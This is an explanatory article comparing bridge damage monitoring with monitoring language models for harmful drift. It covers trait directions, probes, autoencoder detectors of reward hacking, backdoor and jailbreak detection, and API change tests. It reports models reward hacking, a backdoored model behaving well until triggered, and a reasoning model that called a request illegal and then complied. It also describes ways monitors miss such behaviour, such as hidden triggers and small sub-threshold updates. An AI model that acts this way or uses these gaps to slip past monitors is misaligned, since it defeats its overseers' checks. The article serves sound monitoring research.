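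Output probabilities are the closest equivalent to the residuals of a time-series model, because a language model predicts each word (or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Nghiem and colleagues tested one signal based on these probabilities, the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its fine-tuning data. It missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 16% of the safe ones. These errors are not surprising, because the loss usually falls as a model learns its fine-tuning data, whether the data are harmful or harmless.

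A closer copy of Sohn and Farrar's method would run the old version of the model over the new version's answers and record how improbable each word is under the old version. This approach is inferred from the engineering and has not been tested. It would probably detect a change in style easily but miss bad advice written in familiar phrases.

Scored answers need the least access to the model and come closest to what the developer cares about, but finding a rare fault takes many of them. If 1% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Scoring also adds noise. When Nghiem and colleagues had a second AI model rescore the answers, it agreed with the first on which of 36 fine-tuning runs were dangerous, but less well on individual answers (a kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

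### Extracting a trait direction

A developer can use a trait direction to check whether activations have moved towards a particular kind of behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues used seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction by humans), sycophancy and confidence. They followed the same steps for each trait, using the model as it was before any fine-tuning.

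1. Write five system prompts that ask for the trait and five that ask for its opposite. For harmlessness, one prompt describes a safe assistant that refuses harmful requests, and another tells the model to help with anything regardless of harm.
2. Pair each system prompt with the same 30 questions, such as whether it is ever okay to lie. This gives 150 inputs on each side.
3. Record the activations at one chosen layer, at the last position of the input, just before the model starts to answer. Each recording is a list of a few thousand numbers, h.
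4. Average the recordings on each side, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1:

d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖

For example, if activations had two numbers instead of thousands, the averages might be (3, 1) with the trait and (0, −3) without it. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so d = (0.6, 0.8). To measure drift, the developer averages the activations over a set of neutral prompts (Nghiem and colleagues used 115) and takes the dot product of that average with d. If fine-tuning moves the average from (2, 2) to (1, 1), the score falls from 2.8 to 1.4, which means the model has moved away from the trait.

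The extraction takes 300 short passes per trait, and the model does not have to write any answers. Learning what a given movement means takes more work, because it requires fine-tuned models with known behaviour. After that step, all seven directions together missed only 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints.

Persona vectors are an earlier version of the same idea. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced them in 2025 to monitor, predict and reduce changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues, who reproduced the method with a single vector for "evil", report that it takes activations from the model's generated responses instead of from the end of the input. In their best configuration, it missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints but flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. These results are better evidence about using one direction than about persona vectors in general,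 since a developer could extract several.

The trait names only roughly describe what the directions measure. One prompt for the opposite of power-seeking tells the model to be fully corrigible, although corrigibility is a separate trait on the list. Partly for this reason, the directions overlap, and Nghiem and colleagues advise treating the seven as a joint set of coordinates. The directions also depend on how the prompts are worded. When another AI model paraphrased all the prompts, the new directions had an average cosine of 0.88 with the old ones (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), and in one case only 0.65.

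### Choosing the layer

Choosing a layer to monitor is like deciding where to put a sensor on a structure. Nghiem and colleagues chose the layer by steering. They added a multiple of the direction to the activations at several layers while the model wrote, and had an AI judge compare the steered answers with ordinary ones to see whether they showed more of the trait. They required at least 90% of the steered answers to stay coherent, and settled on layers near the middle of each network. The choice made little difference for Llama and Gemma, but other layers gave a noticeably worse monitor for Mistral and Qwen.

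Steering has no obvious equivalent in structural monitoring, where a strain gauge only records what happens. Steering shows that the direction can influence behaviour, but it does not prove that fine-tuning causes harm by moving the model along that direction.

Placement mistakes also matter less in a model than on a bridge, because the developer can record every layer in one run and choose later, while an engineer has to decide beforehand where to glue the gauges. Saint-Venant's principle has no known counterpart for layers. Each layer adds its result to a running total and passes the total to the next layer, so a change in an early layer can still show up in much later ones.

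The prompts may be a closer match for sensor density. A model that misbehaves only on requests containing some trigger could have normal activations on all 115 neutral prompts, much as a gauge a metre from a crack records almost nothing. Nghiem and colleagues did not test such hidden triggers. If the comparison holds, a developer should concentrate test prompts on the subjects where harm would be worst, as engineers concentrate sensors around cargo doors.

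### Probes that predict an unsafe answer

A trained probe uses labelled examples of the behaviour instead of contrasting instructions. It is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. It adds almost no computation while the model is running. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 study, found simple probes competitive with strong text classifiers at detecting harmful content. The probes and classifiers made uncorrelated errors, which is a good reason to use both.

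In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) applied probes to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They chose open models that had become less safe after fine-tuning on mathematics and science. The written reasoning was sometimes misleading. In one case, a model wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not answer, then gave harmful instructions.

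Chan and colleagues gave the models harmful requests, cut off their reasoning after each sentence, and made them answer from that point. An automatic evaluator labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. The probe predicted this label from the last layer's activations at the end of a sentence, compressed to 50 numbers. The researchers scored it by F1, which combines the share of its "safe" predictions that were right with the share of safe answers it found. On one 7-billion-parameter model, the probe scored between 69 and 74 on three sets of requests. GPT-4.1-nano, reading the text of the reasoning, scored between 51 and 55, and random guessing scored between 24 and 33.

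Seven graduate students who were given 60 cases did worse than the probe. Students who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

The probe's advantage is real but less uniform than Chan and colleagues suggest. On a different measure that does not depend on a single threshold, a text classifier beat the probe clearly on one of the DeepSeek-R1 models and slightly on another. GPT-4.1 is now old, and a current model might extract more information from the same text. The study covered only one kind of misbehaviour, complying with harmful requests.

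The probe could predict early, but less accurately. Its F1 rose from about 50 before the model had written any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end, and Chan and colleagues estimate that a reliable prediction requires about half of the reasoning. The starting F1 suggests that the probe gets part of its accuracy from the request itself. That may be useful for blocking answers, but it is less useful for detecting drift, because the score could change when users ask for different things, even if the model stays the same.

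### Reward hacking and sparse autoencoders

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each tends to help represent many things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, and those features often correspond to recognizable concepts. The developer needs a separate one for each layer and usually for each model.

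In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used a model's internal activations to detect reward hacking. A model does this when it exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task, for example by stuffing an answer with keywords that a grader looks for. They fine-tuned two copies of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They then trained autoencoders with 8,000 features on each of the last four layers, and a linear classifier to tell the two copies apart. The monitor averages the classifier's output over all the words and layers and flags an answer if the average is at least 0.5.

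The test used held-out copies fine-tuned on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples. The monitor's average score rose with the share of these examples, although it levelled off in Qwen. Using GPT-4o's judgements of the answers as the reference, the monitor's F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 across all the copies trained on some reward-hacking data.

In Llama the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. A monitor that stopped after the first few sentences to save computing time would work better on Llama than on Qwen.

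These F1 scores are hard to interpret on their own, because a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.89 if 80% of a copy's answers were reward hacks. The training labels also recorded which copy was running, not whether a particular answer was a hack, and the two copies had learned from different datasets, so the classifier may partly detect differences in subject or style. In Nghiem and colleagues' comparison, which used a different autoencoder and a different kind of harm, autoencoder features did worse than the plain mean shift, missing at least 32% of the dangerous checkpoints.

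### When a probe measures something else

A probe can score very well by detecting a nuisance, meaning something that merely accompanies the behaviour in its training data. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe to detect when a web page shows an AI agent a banner with malicious instructions. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random attacked page above a random clean one, was 0.998. When they replaced the instructions with gibberish in the same banner, font and position, the probe still rated those pages as attacks and could not reliably distinguish the gibberish from the real instructions. It had probably learned to detect banners with text in them, though Li and colleagues had only 20 test cases and do not rule out that it also responded to meaning.

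For attacks hidden in a page's text, a classifier given only four numbers, mostly about the length of the prompt and the agent's progress, separated attacked from clean inputs perfectly. The probes reached only 0.71 and 0.77. A developer should run this kind of check, which takes minutes, before trusting any probe.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) measured how much probes with nearly equal accuracy can differ in their response to a feature they are not meant to detect. In one test, the probes had to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service, and in 90% of the training reviews the opinion of the food matched the opinion of the service. Among probes on the Qwen model that were statistically tied for accuracy, changing only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. Replacing neutral words with synonyms, as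 a placebo, moved the scores very little.

The most effective remedy was balancing the training data so that the nuisance no longer predicted the answer, which removed most of the effect. Where that is impossible, the developer can choose among probes by testing them on conflict cases, such as reviews that praise the food and criticize the service. The developer can also remove the nuisance's direction from the activations before training the probe. On the restaurant reviews, these two steps together cut the shift from 69% to 34% on Qwen, with almost no loss of accuracy. They only work for a nuisance that somebody has thought of. Klein did not test probes for deception or other safety-related behaviour.

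Two other controls do not require naming the nuisance's content in advance. The first compares the probe with random directions in the same activations. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), many scores that looked high were no better than those of random directions. The second, a control task, trains an identical probe on substitute labels that it can predict only from some irrelevant structure, then subtracts its score from the real probe's. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a control task to check whether its probes were merely detecting position in the reasoning. All 50 of its main probes beat their controls, by about 0.27 in AUC on average.

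The most useful control for a drift monitor is probably a pair of models fine-tuned on the same prompts, one with harmful answers and one with harmless ones. Nghiem and colleagues built such pairs from questions about extreme sports. Reward-hacking monitors could use the same design, with one copy trained to cheat on a set of tasks and the other trained on honest answers to the same tasks. A classifier trained on those two copies could not succeed by recognizing the subject of the training data.

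## Recording a baseline and measuring departure from it

Once engineers have chosen their features, they record a baseline by measuring them on a structure they believe to be sound, then look for later measurements that do not fit it. This approach is called novelty detection, and engineers rely on it because even old structures provide few examples of damage. Farrar and colleagues point out that engineers design expensive structures conservatively, so damage within the design life is rare. When damage does occur, the owner either retires the structure, which ends the monitoring, or repairs it, which changes its normal state and requires a new baseline.

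AI developers can produce harmful models on purpose and use them to train a monitor, but a monitor trained on some kinds of harm can miss others. Nghiem and colleagues recalibrated their seven-trait monitor with some of the harmful datasets left out. Without three sets of harmful advice, it missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, it missed 68%. A novelty detector needs no harmful examples, though it will also flag harmless changes.

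### A distance that allows for correlation

With a single feature, a monitor can count how many standard deviations a new value lies from the baseline average. With several features it also has to allow for the way they move together. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis squared distance:

D = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of new measurements, m is the baseline average of each feature, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how closely each pair of features varies together.

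Suppose the features are two natural frequencies of a bridge, rescaled so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Warm weather lowers both, so their correlation is 0.9. The formula becomes

D = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

At (2, 2), both frequencies are two standard deviations above average, and D = 0.8/0.19 ≈ 4.2. At (1, −1), one frequency is one standard deviation above average and the other is one below, and D = 3.8/0.19 = 20. If the measurements follow a normal distribution whose mean and covariance are known exactly, only 1% of healthy readings have D above 9.2. With 9.2 as the threshold, the monitor flags (1, −1) but not (2, 2), although (1, −1) is only half as far from the average in straight-line distance.

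This is because healthy readings vary much more along the line where both frequencies rise and fall together (variance 1.9) than along the line where one rises as the other falls (variance 0.1). The ordinary squared distances of the two points are 8 and 2, and dividing each by the variance in its direction gives 8/1.9 ≈ 4.2 and 2/0.1 = 20. Two high frequencies are probably the result of a cold day, but weather rarely moves the frequencies in opposite directions.

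In practice engineers have to estimate the mean and covariance from limited data, and they check many readings at once. Cross, Manson and colleagues (2012), in *Features for damage detection with insensitivity to environmental and operational variations*, set the limit with a Monte Carlo method, meaning repeated random simulation:

1. Fill a table the same size as the real dataset with random numbers from a normal distribution.
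2. Calculate D for every row and keep only the largest value.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results.
4. For a 1% test, take the value that only 1% of the results exceed.

This limit is higher than the one for a single reading because the largest of many healthy scores is usually well above a typical one. For 100 readings of two features with a known mean and covariance, it would be about 18.4 instead of 9.2. The point (1, −1) would still set off the alarm. The simulation assumes that healthy features are normally distributed. If real ones produce extreme values more often, there will be more false alarms than the limit was set to allow.

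### More activations than prompts

The formula fails when applied directly to a language model's activations. Nghiem and colleagues used 115 neutral prompts, and some of their models have 4,096 activations at each layer, which gives a covariance matrix S with about 8.4 million distinct entries. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) explains that n samples can vary in at most n − 1 independent directions, or 114 here. The measured variance is zero in the other 3,982 directions, so S does not have the inverse that the formula requires.

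Software can avoid this problem by using a pseudoinverse, which leaves out directions with no measured variance. But a change confined to those directions would then score zero, however large. The same work found that a detector of off-topic requests performed poorly when its covariance was estimated from only 60 data points. Developers have three better options, though each has a drawback.

Tracking seven trait directions requires a covariance matrix with only 28 distinct entries, which 115 prompts can estimate reasonably well. The results depend heavily on which directions the developer chooses. Nghiem and colleagues, who fed the movement along each direction into a trained predictor instead of calculating a Mahalanobis distance, missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints with their alignment traits, 36.9% with seven directions for qualities such as formality, humour and warmth, and 43.9% with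 seven random directions. Well-chosen directions make the monitor sensitive, but it cannot detect a change at right angles to all of them.

**Principal components** are the directions in which the data vary most, so nobody has to choose traits. In the bridge example, the first principal component is the line along which both frequencies rise together. A monitor that kept only that component would give (1, −1) a score of zero and miss the damage. Nghiem and colleagues calculated their components from the shifts caused by fine-tuning, which avoids part of this problem, but their best version still missed 18% of dangerous checkpoints. Versions with more flexible predictors missed 49% to 59%, probably because the predictors overfitted the calibration data.

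**Shrinkage.** This mixes the measured covariance with a simple matrix that has an inverse:

S′ = (1 − α)S + α(tr S/d)I

Here d is the number of features, tr S/d is their average variance, I is the identity matrix, and α is between 0 and 1. Every direction now has some variance, so the inverse exists and the monitor can respond to movement in any direction. However, it becomes less sensitive in the directions where healthy readings vary least. With α = 0.1, the variance along the (1, −1) line rises from 0.10 to 0.19, and the score of that point falls from 20 to 10.5. The alarm limit also falls, but by a smaller proportion. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses a simpler variant, adding the same constant to every feature's variance. *TrajGuard* (2026) first reduces the activations to principal components and then applies shrinkage.

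*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) uses only 200 clean examples. Min and colleagues record how much the activations change from each layer to the next, divide each change by its own standard deviation, and combine the results into one score per layer. This step ignores correlations between activations. In the bridge example it would score (2, 2) at 8 and (1, −1) at 2, wrongly ranking (2, 2) as the more abnormal. But it leaves only 28 to 48 layer scores, few enough to estimate their covariance using shrinkage. To set the alarm limit, they leave out each clean example in turn, refit the covariance and score the example they left out, because an example looks more normal than it should if it was included in the fit.

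The monitor flagged 92% to 100% of prompts that used a well-known role-play script to bypass a model's safety training. In tests with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, it wrongly flagged 12% to 16% of clean inputs, against a target of 10%. Min and colleagues also report that the most informative anomalies appear where clean activations vary least, which is another reason not to keep only the largest principal components.

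These detectors look for unusual inputs to a fixed model, whereas a drift monitor looks for changes in the model while the inputs stay fixed. Its baseline therefore has to show how much harmless versions of the model differ. Activations hardly vary between runs when the weights and prompts are both fixed, so a baseline made of repeated runs would flag every new version, harmful or not. The developer has to measure several harmless versions instead, and each one supplies a single data point once its activations are averaged over the prompts. Twenty harmless versions would show variation in at most 19 directions, which makes a short list of features even more important. This approach is an inference from the engineering, since the tests above did not build a baseline from a series of harmless releases.

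### Baselines for models behind an API

Testers who can reach a model only through an API have to build the baseline from its outputs. Those outputs vary at random, so testers need a two-sample test to check whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same distribution.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) had models continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages. They compared pairs of answers by counting the positions at which both had the same token (a word or piece of a word). Their statistic is the average number of matches between two old answers, plus the average between two new answers, minus twice the average between an old answer and a new one. If two old answers match at 20 positions on average, two new answers also at 20, and an old and a new answer at 17, the statistic is 20 + 20 − 34 = 6. To judge whether 6 is large, one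 can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and count how often the statistic is at least 6.

With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a real change about three times in four (median power 77.4%). It was weak at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It could usually detect fine-tuning on code from the Wikipedia passages alone, so test prompts need not match the subject of the fine-tuning. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (particular models on particular providers' servers) that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

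*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports worse results for the same test, whose power to detect quantization of a smaller model stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. The paper also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different inference software. A user who takes the baseline from one company's servers and the new sample from another's may therefore mistake a difference in software for drift in the model.

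Later methods use less text and get more information from it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and requests one token, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because servers process requests in batches of varying size. The method therefore averages each token's value over several requests, takes the mean absolute difference between the old and new averages, and uses the same kind of shuffling to test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

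The method had an AUC of 0.915 in tests on 290 altered copies of five open models, some changed only slightly. Model Equality Testing had an AUC of 0.670, and a set of 100 algebra questions had 0.878. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with this method, $146 with Model Equality Testing and $332 with the algebra questions. The method could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but every method had difficulty with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and makes much smaller changes to the weights.

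Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. Hourly checks on 189 endpoints over more than four months found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. None of the providers contacted confirmed a particular change, though one said it made changes regularly. The true number of changes is unknown, so an error rate cannot be calculated from the field study.

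*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need token probabilities. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. With randomness set to its minimum, a model normally gives the same first token every time. Near a tie, tiny fluctuations on the servers make it alternate between the two, and a small change in the weights can make it return only one of them. To find these prompts, the researchers send random short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one reply. They found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how extensively they searched.

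The method had an AUC of 0.9 on a similar set of altered models at a cost of $2.20 a year, while Model Equality Testing reached at most 0.61 at the same cost. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. A public notice from Together AI confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected an old Mistral model's name to a larger model. The earlier field study could not confirm any of its alarms.

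*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* describes a fourth method, Stability Monitor, which collects many short answers and converts them into lists of numbers before comparing them. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) made five changes to a model they hosted themselves, including quantization and a switch to different inference software. The monitor detected four of the changes at the next hourly check, but took 18 checks to detect the fifth, a slight reduction in the randomness of the answers.

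| Method | What it compares | Answers per check | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Tokens throughout the answer | About 250 | Original weights or earlier answers |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | 1 an hour in the field study, pooled in groups of 24 | The previous 24 answers |
| Border inputs | First token at near ties | 15 | 50 answers per prompt, kept fixed |
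| Stability Monitor | Short answers converted to numbers | 800 | Fixed until an alarm, then replaced |

These methods come from statistics rather than structural monitoring, but they serve the same purpose as a bridge's baseline and have worked on commercial systems. Like Sohn and Farrar's chart for the concrete column, they detect drift, not damage. A border input is an extreme case because its sensitivity comes from a near tie unrelated to safety or quality.

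### What the baseline describes

A baseline is useful only if the people using it know which system it came from. OpenAI offers dated model names that are meant to stay fixed, and its older API returns a code with each response identifying the configuration that produced it. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent one prompt repeatedly under six model names for two months and collected 69,600 of these codes. The four dated names each returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses under any of the six names.

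Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even dated names do not identify a stable system. That is true of the serving configuration, but the codes do not show whether the answers changed meaningfully. The log-probability study found no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints in 2025, including one with a dated name that later returned 129 codes in the 2026 survey. Both results can be right, because the periods differ and the 2025 alarm limit was strict. Together they suggest that many configuration changes have little effect on the output. An outside user should therefore spread baseline requests over several days to include the usual mix of servers. A null test, which compares the baseline with itself, would then show how much of the apparent drift is noise.

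### Baselines that are too short or too late

Cross and colleagues show what happens when a baseline covers too few conditions. They sent ultrasonic waves through a carbon-fibre plate once a minute and used the signal strength at 50 frequencies as features. They kept the plate at 25°C for the first 22.5 hours, then cycled the temperature between 10°C and 30°C. About 41 hours into the test, they drilled a 10 mm hole in the plate.

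With a baseline from the constant-temperature period alone, the monitor accepted nearly all the other readings from that period but flagged most of the readings from the temperature cycles, when the plate was still undamaged. Adding almost two temperature cycles to the baseline reduced the scores, but many healthy readings still exceeded the limit. A longer baseline may not solve the problem completely, because Cross and colleagues warn that a very broad definition of normal can hide real damage. Recording an AI model's baseline from only one day's users or one group of servers would be the same mistake as using only the constant-temperature period.

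A baseline recorded after the harm has begun can make a harmful model look normal. Min and colleagues assume that a backdoored model behaves well until someone uses its trigger. But in two of their 56 test cases, the model already misbehaved on clean prompts when the baseline was recorded, and the monitor missed about 77% of the triggered attacks. They leave both cases out of their main averages. Including them raises the average share of missed attacks from 4.2% to 9.4% for Llama and from 1.3% to 6.8% for the larger Qwen model. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor also failed on models that were misaligned from the start. Statistics cannot show that a baseline is healthy, so the developer has to check the model's behaviour against a written standard before recording one.

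### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline stays the same until someone decides to replace it, while a moving baseline consists of recent measurements and updates automatically. Moving baselines are convenient because they adapt to harmless changes, but they also adapt to slow harmful ones.

Suppose a feature drifts by 0.1 standard deviations a day and the monitor takes one independent reading an hour. After 30 days, the feature has shifted 3 standard deviations from a fixed baseline. If the monitor uses a moving baseline and compares the average of the latest 24 readings with the average of the 24 before them, the expected difference is only 0.1 standard deviations, however long the drift continues. Noise alone makes two such averages differ by about √(2/24) ≈ 0.29 standard deviations, so the monitor would probably never raise an alarm.

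The log-probability field study compared adjacent windows of this kind and flagged a change only if the difference exceeded an absolute limit and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. These rules suit detecting the sudden replacement of one model by another. But a provider could make ten small updates, each below the limit, and move a model far from where it started without triggering an alarm. The field study did not test this, but it is likely given these thresholds.

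Stability Monitor avoids the problem by keeping its baseline fixed until the accumulated evidence of a change is strong enough. It then records the change and automatically adopts the newest measurements as the baseline. In the controlled tests, this gave one alarm per change, followed by quiet, which suits a user who wants a log of changes. But the quiet doesn't mean the change was harmless. If an update makes a model more willing to help with dangerous requests, the monitor raises one alarm and then treats that behaviour as normal. Leshin and colleagues built it to measure stability, so this limitation matters only to someone who wants to use it to detect damage.

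A developer can keep both a fixed and a moving baseline. The fixed baseline should come from the last version whose behaviour people have examined and accepted, and it should change only when they accept another, much as engineers record a new baseline after a repair. The moving baseline helps to date a sudden change. Someone outside the company usually cannot run the accepted version on new test prompts later, so it makes sense for them to record answers to more prompts than the monitor needs at first.

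## Removing the effects of temperature and traffic from structural measurements

Weather often changes a bridge's natural frequencies more than serious damage would. In *A Regime-Switching Cointegration Approach for Removing Environmental and Operational Variations*, Shi, Worden and Cross (2018) report that deliberate damage to the I-40 bridge in Albuquerque, New Mexico, changed its first natural frequency by 2% to 6%, whereas temperature can change a bridge's frequencies by 5% to 10%.

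The original measurements look worse for damage detection than this summary suggests. The bridge was due for demolition, so in September 1993 engineers could cut one of its two main steel girders with a torch. They cut it in four stages and shook the deck with a hydraulic machine after each one. Farrar and Jauregui (1996), in *Damage Detection Algorithms Applied to Experimental and Numerical Modal Data*, give these results:

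| State of the girder | First natural frequency | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 2.48 Hz | |
| 0.6 m cut in the web, the girder's vertical plate | 2.52 Hz | +1.6% |
| Cut extended to the bottom of the web | 2.52 Hz | +1.6% |
| Half of the bottom flange cut as well | 2.46 Hz | −0.8% |
| Whole bottom flange cut | 2.30 Hz | −7.3% |

After the first two cuts the frequency was higher than before. Cutting a girder does not stiffen it, so something else must have changed between the tests, although Farrar and Jauregui describe the weather as similar throughout. They considered only the last cut's effect significant. By then the top flange and the upper 1.2 m of the web were carrying the whole load at the cut, and Farrar and Jauregui note that a warning at this stage would come too late to be much use.

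Traffic has a comparable effect because vehicles add mass. *A cointegration approach for heteroscedastic data based on a time series decomposition* (Shi, Worden and Cross, 2019) puts the daily effect of traffic at up to 5.4% of the first frequency of a plate-girder bridge, the same type as the I-40 bridge.

Engineers call these harmless changes environmental and operational variation. Normalization means removing the effect of this variation from a feature. Of the four main ways to do this, two require measurements of the conditions and two use only the structure's response.

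### A separate baseline for each condition

The simplest method is to compare readings taken at similar temperatures. The engineer records the temperature with each reading, sorts the readings from the healthy structure into temperature bands, and calculates a mean, a covariance and an alarm limit for each band. The monitor then compares each new reading only with the baseline for its band.

Cross and colleagues expect separate baselines for each band of conditions to restore some of the sensitivity that a single broad baseline loses, because a frequency that is normal in July can be abnormal in January. Collecting enough data for every baseline takes a long time. Bands of 5°C between −10°C and 30°C require eight baselines. Adding three levels of traffic makes 24, and some combinations, such as heavy traffic at −10°C, may occur for only a few hours a year. The method also assumes that conditions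 within a band are similar enough not to matter, which may not be true if the engineer sorts by temperature but the bridge responds mainly to wind.

### Regression on measured conditions

Regression uses all the healthy readings together, so it needs fewer of them. It has four steps:

1. Record the feature and the conditions together while the structure is healthy.
2. Fit an equation that predicts the feature from the conditions, such as f = aT + b for a frequency f and a temperature T.
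3. For each new reading, subtract the predicted value from the measured one.
4. Monitor the difference, which should stay near zero unless something other than the measured conditions has changed.

Measuring the right conditions matters because warming can lower a bridge's natural frequency more than severe damage does. Mahowald, Maas and colleagues monitored a bridge in Useldange, Luxembourg, for four years and reported the results in *Some conclusions from the measurements of temperatures and their gradients*. The bridge has steel girders, a concrete slab and an unusually thick layer of asphalt. Its first natural frequency, about 4.5 Hz, falls by 0.7% for each 1°C of warming. A 20°C rise therefore lowers it by 14%, whereas severe damage typically lowers a concrete bridge's frequency by about 10%.

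Mahowald and colleagues first fitted a straight line relating the bridge's frequency to the temperature of its concrete. The line captured the trend, but the readings still scattered around it in a band 13% wide, easily enough to hide severe damage. They scattered partly because different parts of the bridge are at different temperatures. On a sunny summer day, the steel warms quickly and the concrete follows about seven hours later.

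They then fitted separate lines according to how much warmer or colder the steel was than the concrete. The lines had nearly the same slope but different heights. With the concrete at 10°C, the 2008 lines give 4.57 Hz when the steel is 7°C to 10°C colder than the concrete, and 4.34 Hz when it is 3°C to 6°C warmer. An engineer who had measured only the concrete's temperature could have mistaken this 5% difference for damage.

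Mahowald and colleagues also tried using only readings taken when the concrete was between 0°C and 15°C and the temperatures were hardly changing. This narrowed the scatter by about a quarter. It is an easy improvement when looking for slow damage such as corrosion, because engineers can wait for a cloudy week, but an owner can't wait that long to check a girder after a lorry has hit it.

Regression also assumes the fitted equation holds for conditions outside the training data. A straight line fitted in spring may be badly wrong in a hard frost. Some of the scatter also has causes that people don't usually measure. On large concrete bridges, for example, a heavy lorry shakes the structure harder than a motorcycle, and the frequency drops slightly as the shaking gets stronger.

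### Two frequencies and no thermometer

Temperature usually affects several features at once, so an engineer can sometimes combine them in a way that cancels its effect. Suppose a healthy bridge has two natural frequencies, in hertz, that depend on the temperature T in degrees Celsius:

y₁ = 10 − 0.02T

y₂ = 5 − 0.01T

Each degree of warming lowers y₁ twice as much as y₂, so the combination y₁ − 2y₂ is zero at any temperature. If damage lowers y₂ alone by 0.05 Hz, the combination rises to 0.10 Hz, whatever the temperature. An engineer watching only y₂ could not tell this damage from a rise of 5°C.

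But if the damage lowers y₁ by 0.10 Hz and y₂ by 0.05 Hz, the combination is still zero and does not reveal the damage. A different combination would not help, because the damaged bridge now has exactly the frequencies that a healthy one would have on a day 5°C warmer. Both frequencies have dropped by 1%, which is what a uniform 2% loss of stiffness would do.

Measuring the temperature would reveal this damage. At 20°C, regression predicts 9.60 Hz and 4.80 Hz, while the damaged bridge gives 9.50 Hz and 4.75 Hz. Methods that don't use measured conditions need fewer sensors, but they cannot detect damage that shifts the frequencies in the same way as the weather. Local damage is less likely to do this, because it usually affects some frequencies or sensor readings more than others.

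### Minor principal components

With 50 features, nobody can find a useful combination by inspection. Principal component analysis offers a systematic way to look for one. A monitor that keeps only the largest components can miss damage, as the last section showed, so this method does the opposite:

1. Collect healthy readings over a wide range of conditions.
2. Calculate the principal components and rank them by how much of the variation each accounts for.
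3. Discard the largest, on the assumption that the weather and traffic caused most of the variation.
4. Calculate the scores of new readings on the remaining minor components, and measure their distance from the baseline.

In the two-frequency example, the healthy readings lie along a line on which y₁ changes twice as fast as y₂. The largest component has the direction (2, 1)/√5. The minor component is perpendicular to it, with direction (1, −2)/√5, and its score is (y₁ − 2y₂)/√5. Apart from the scaling, this is the combination found above.

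The method assumes that harmless variation is linear and that damage has some effect outside the discarded directions. The engineer must also choose how many components to discard. Neumann, Mendler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Reconstruction and Monitoring of Load Test Data under Varying Environmental Conditions* that discarding too few leaves some weather effects in the data, while discarding too many may remove the evidence of damage.

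### Cointegration

Cointegration comes from econometrics. The prices of crude oil and heating oil wander together over the years, so a suitable combination of the two stays close to a fixed value. A series is stationary if its average and spread do not change over time. Signals are cointegrated if each is non-stationary but some linear combination of them is stationary. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in the movements of two hangers on the Tamar Bridge in England, which share a trend because the same temperature and traffic affect both.

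The usual way to find the combination is the Johansen procedure, which fits this equation to the healthy data:

Δyₜ = Πyₜ₋₁ + B₁Δyₜ₋₁ + … + eₜ

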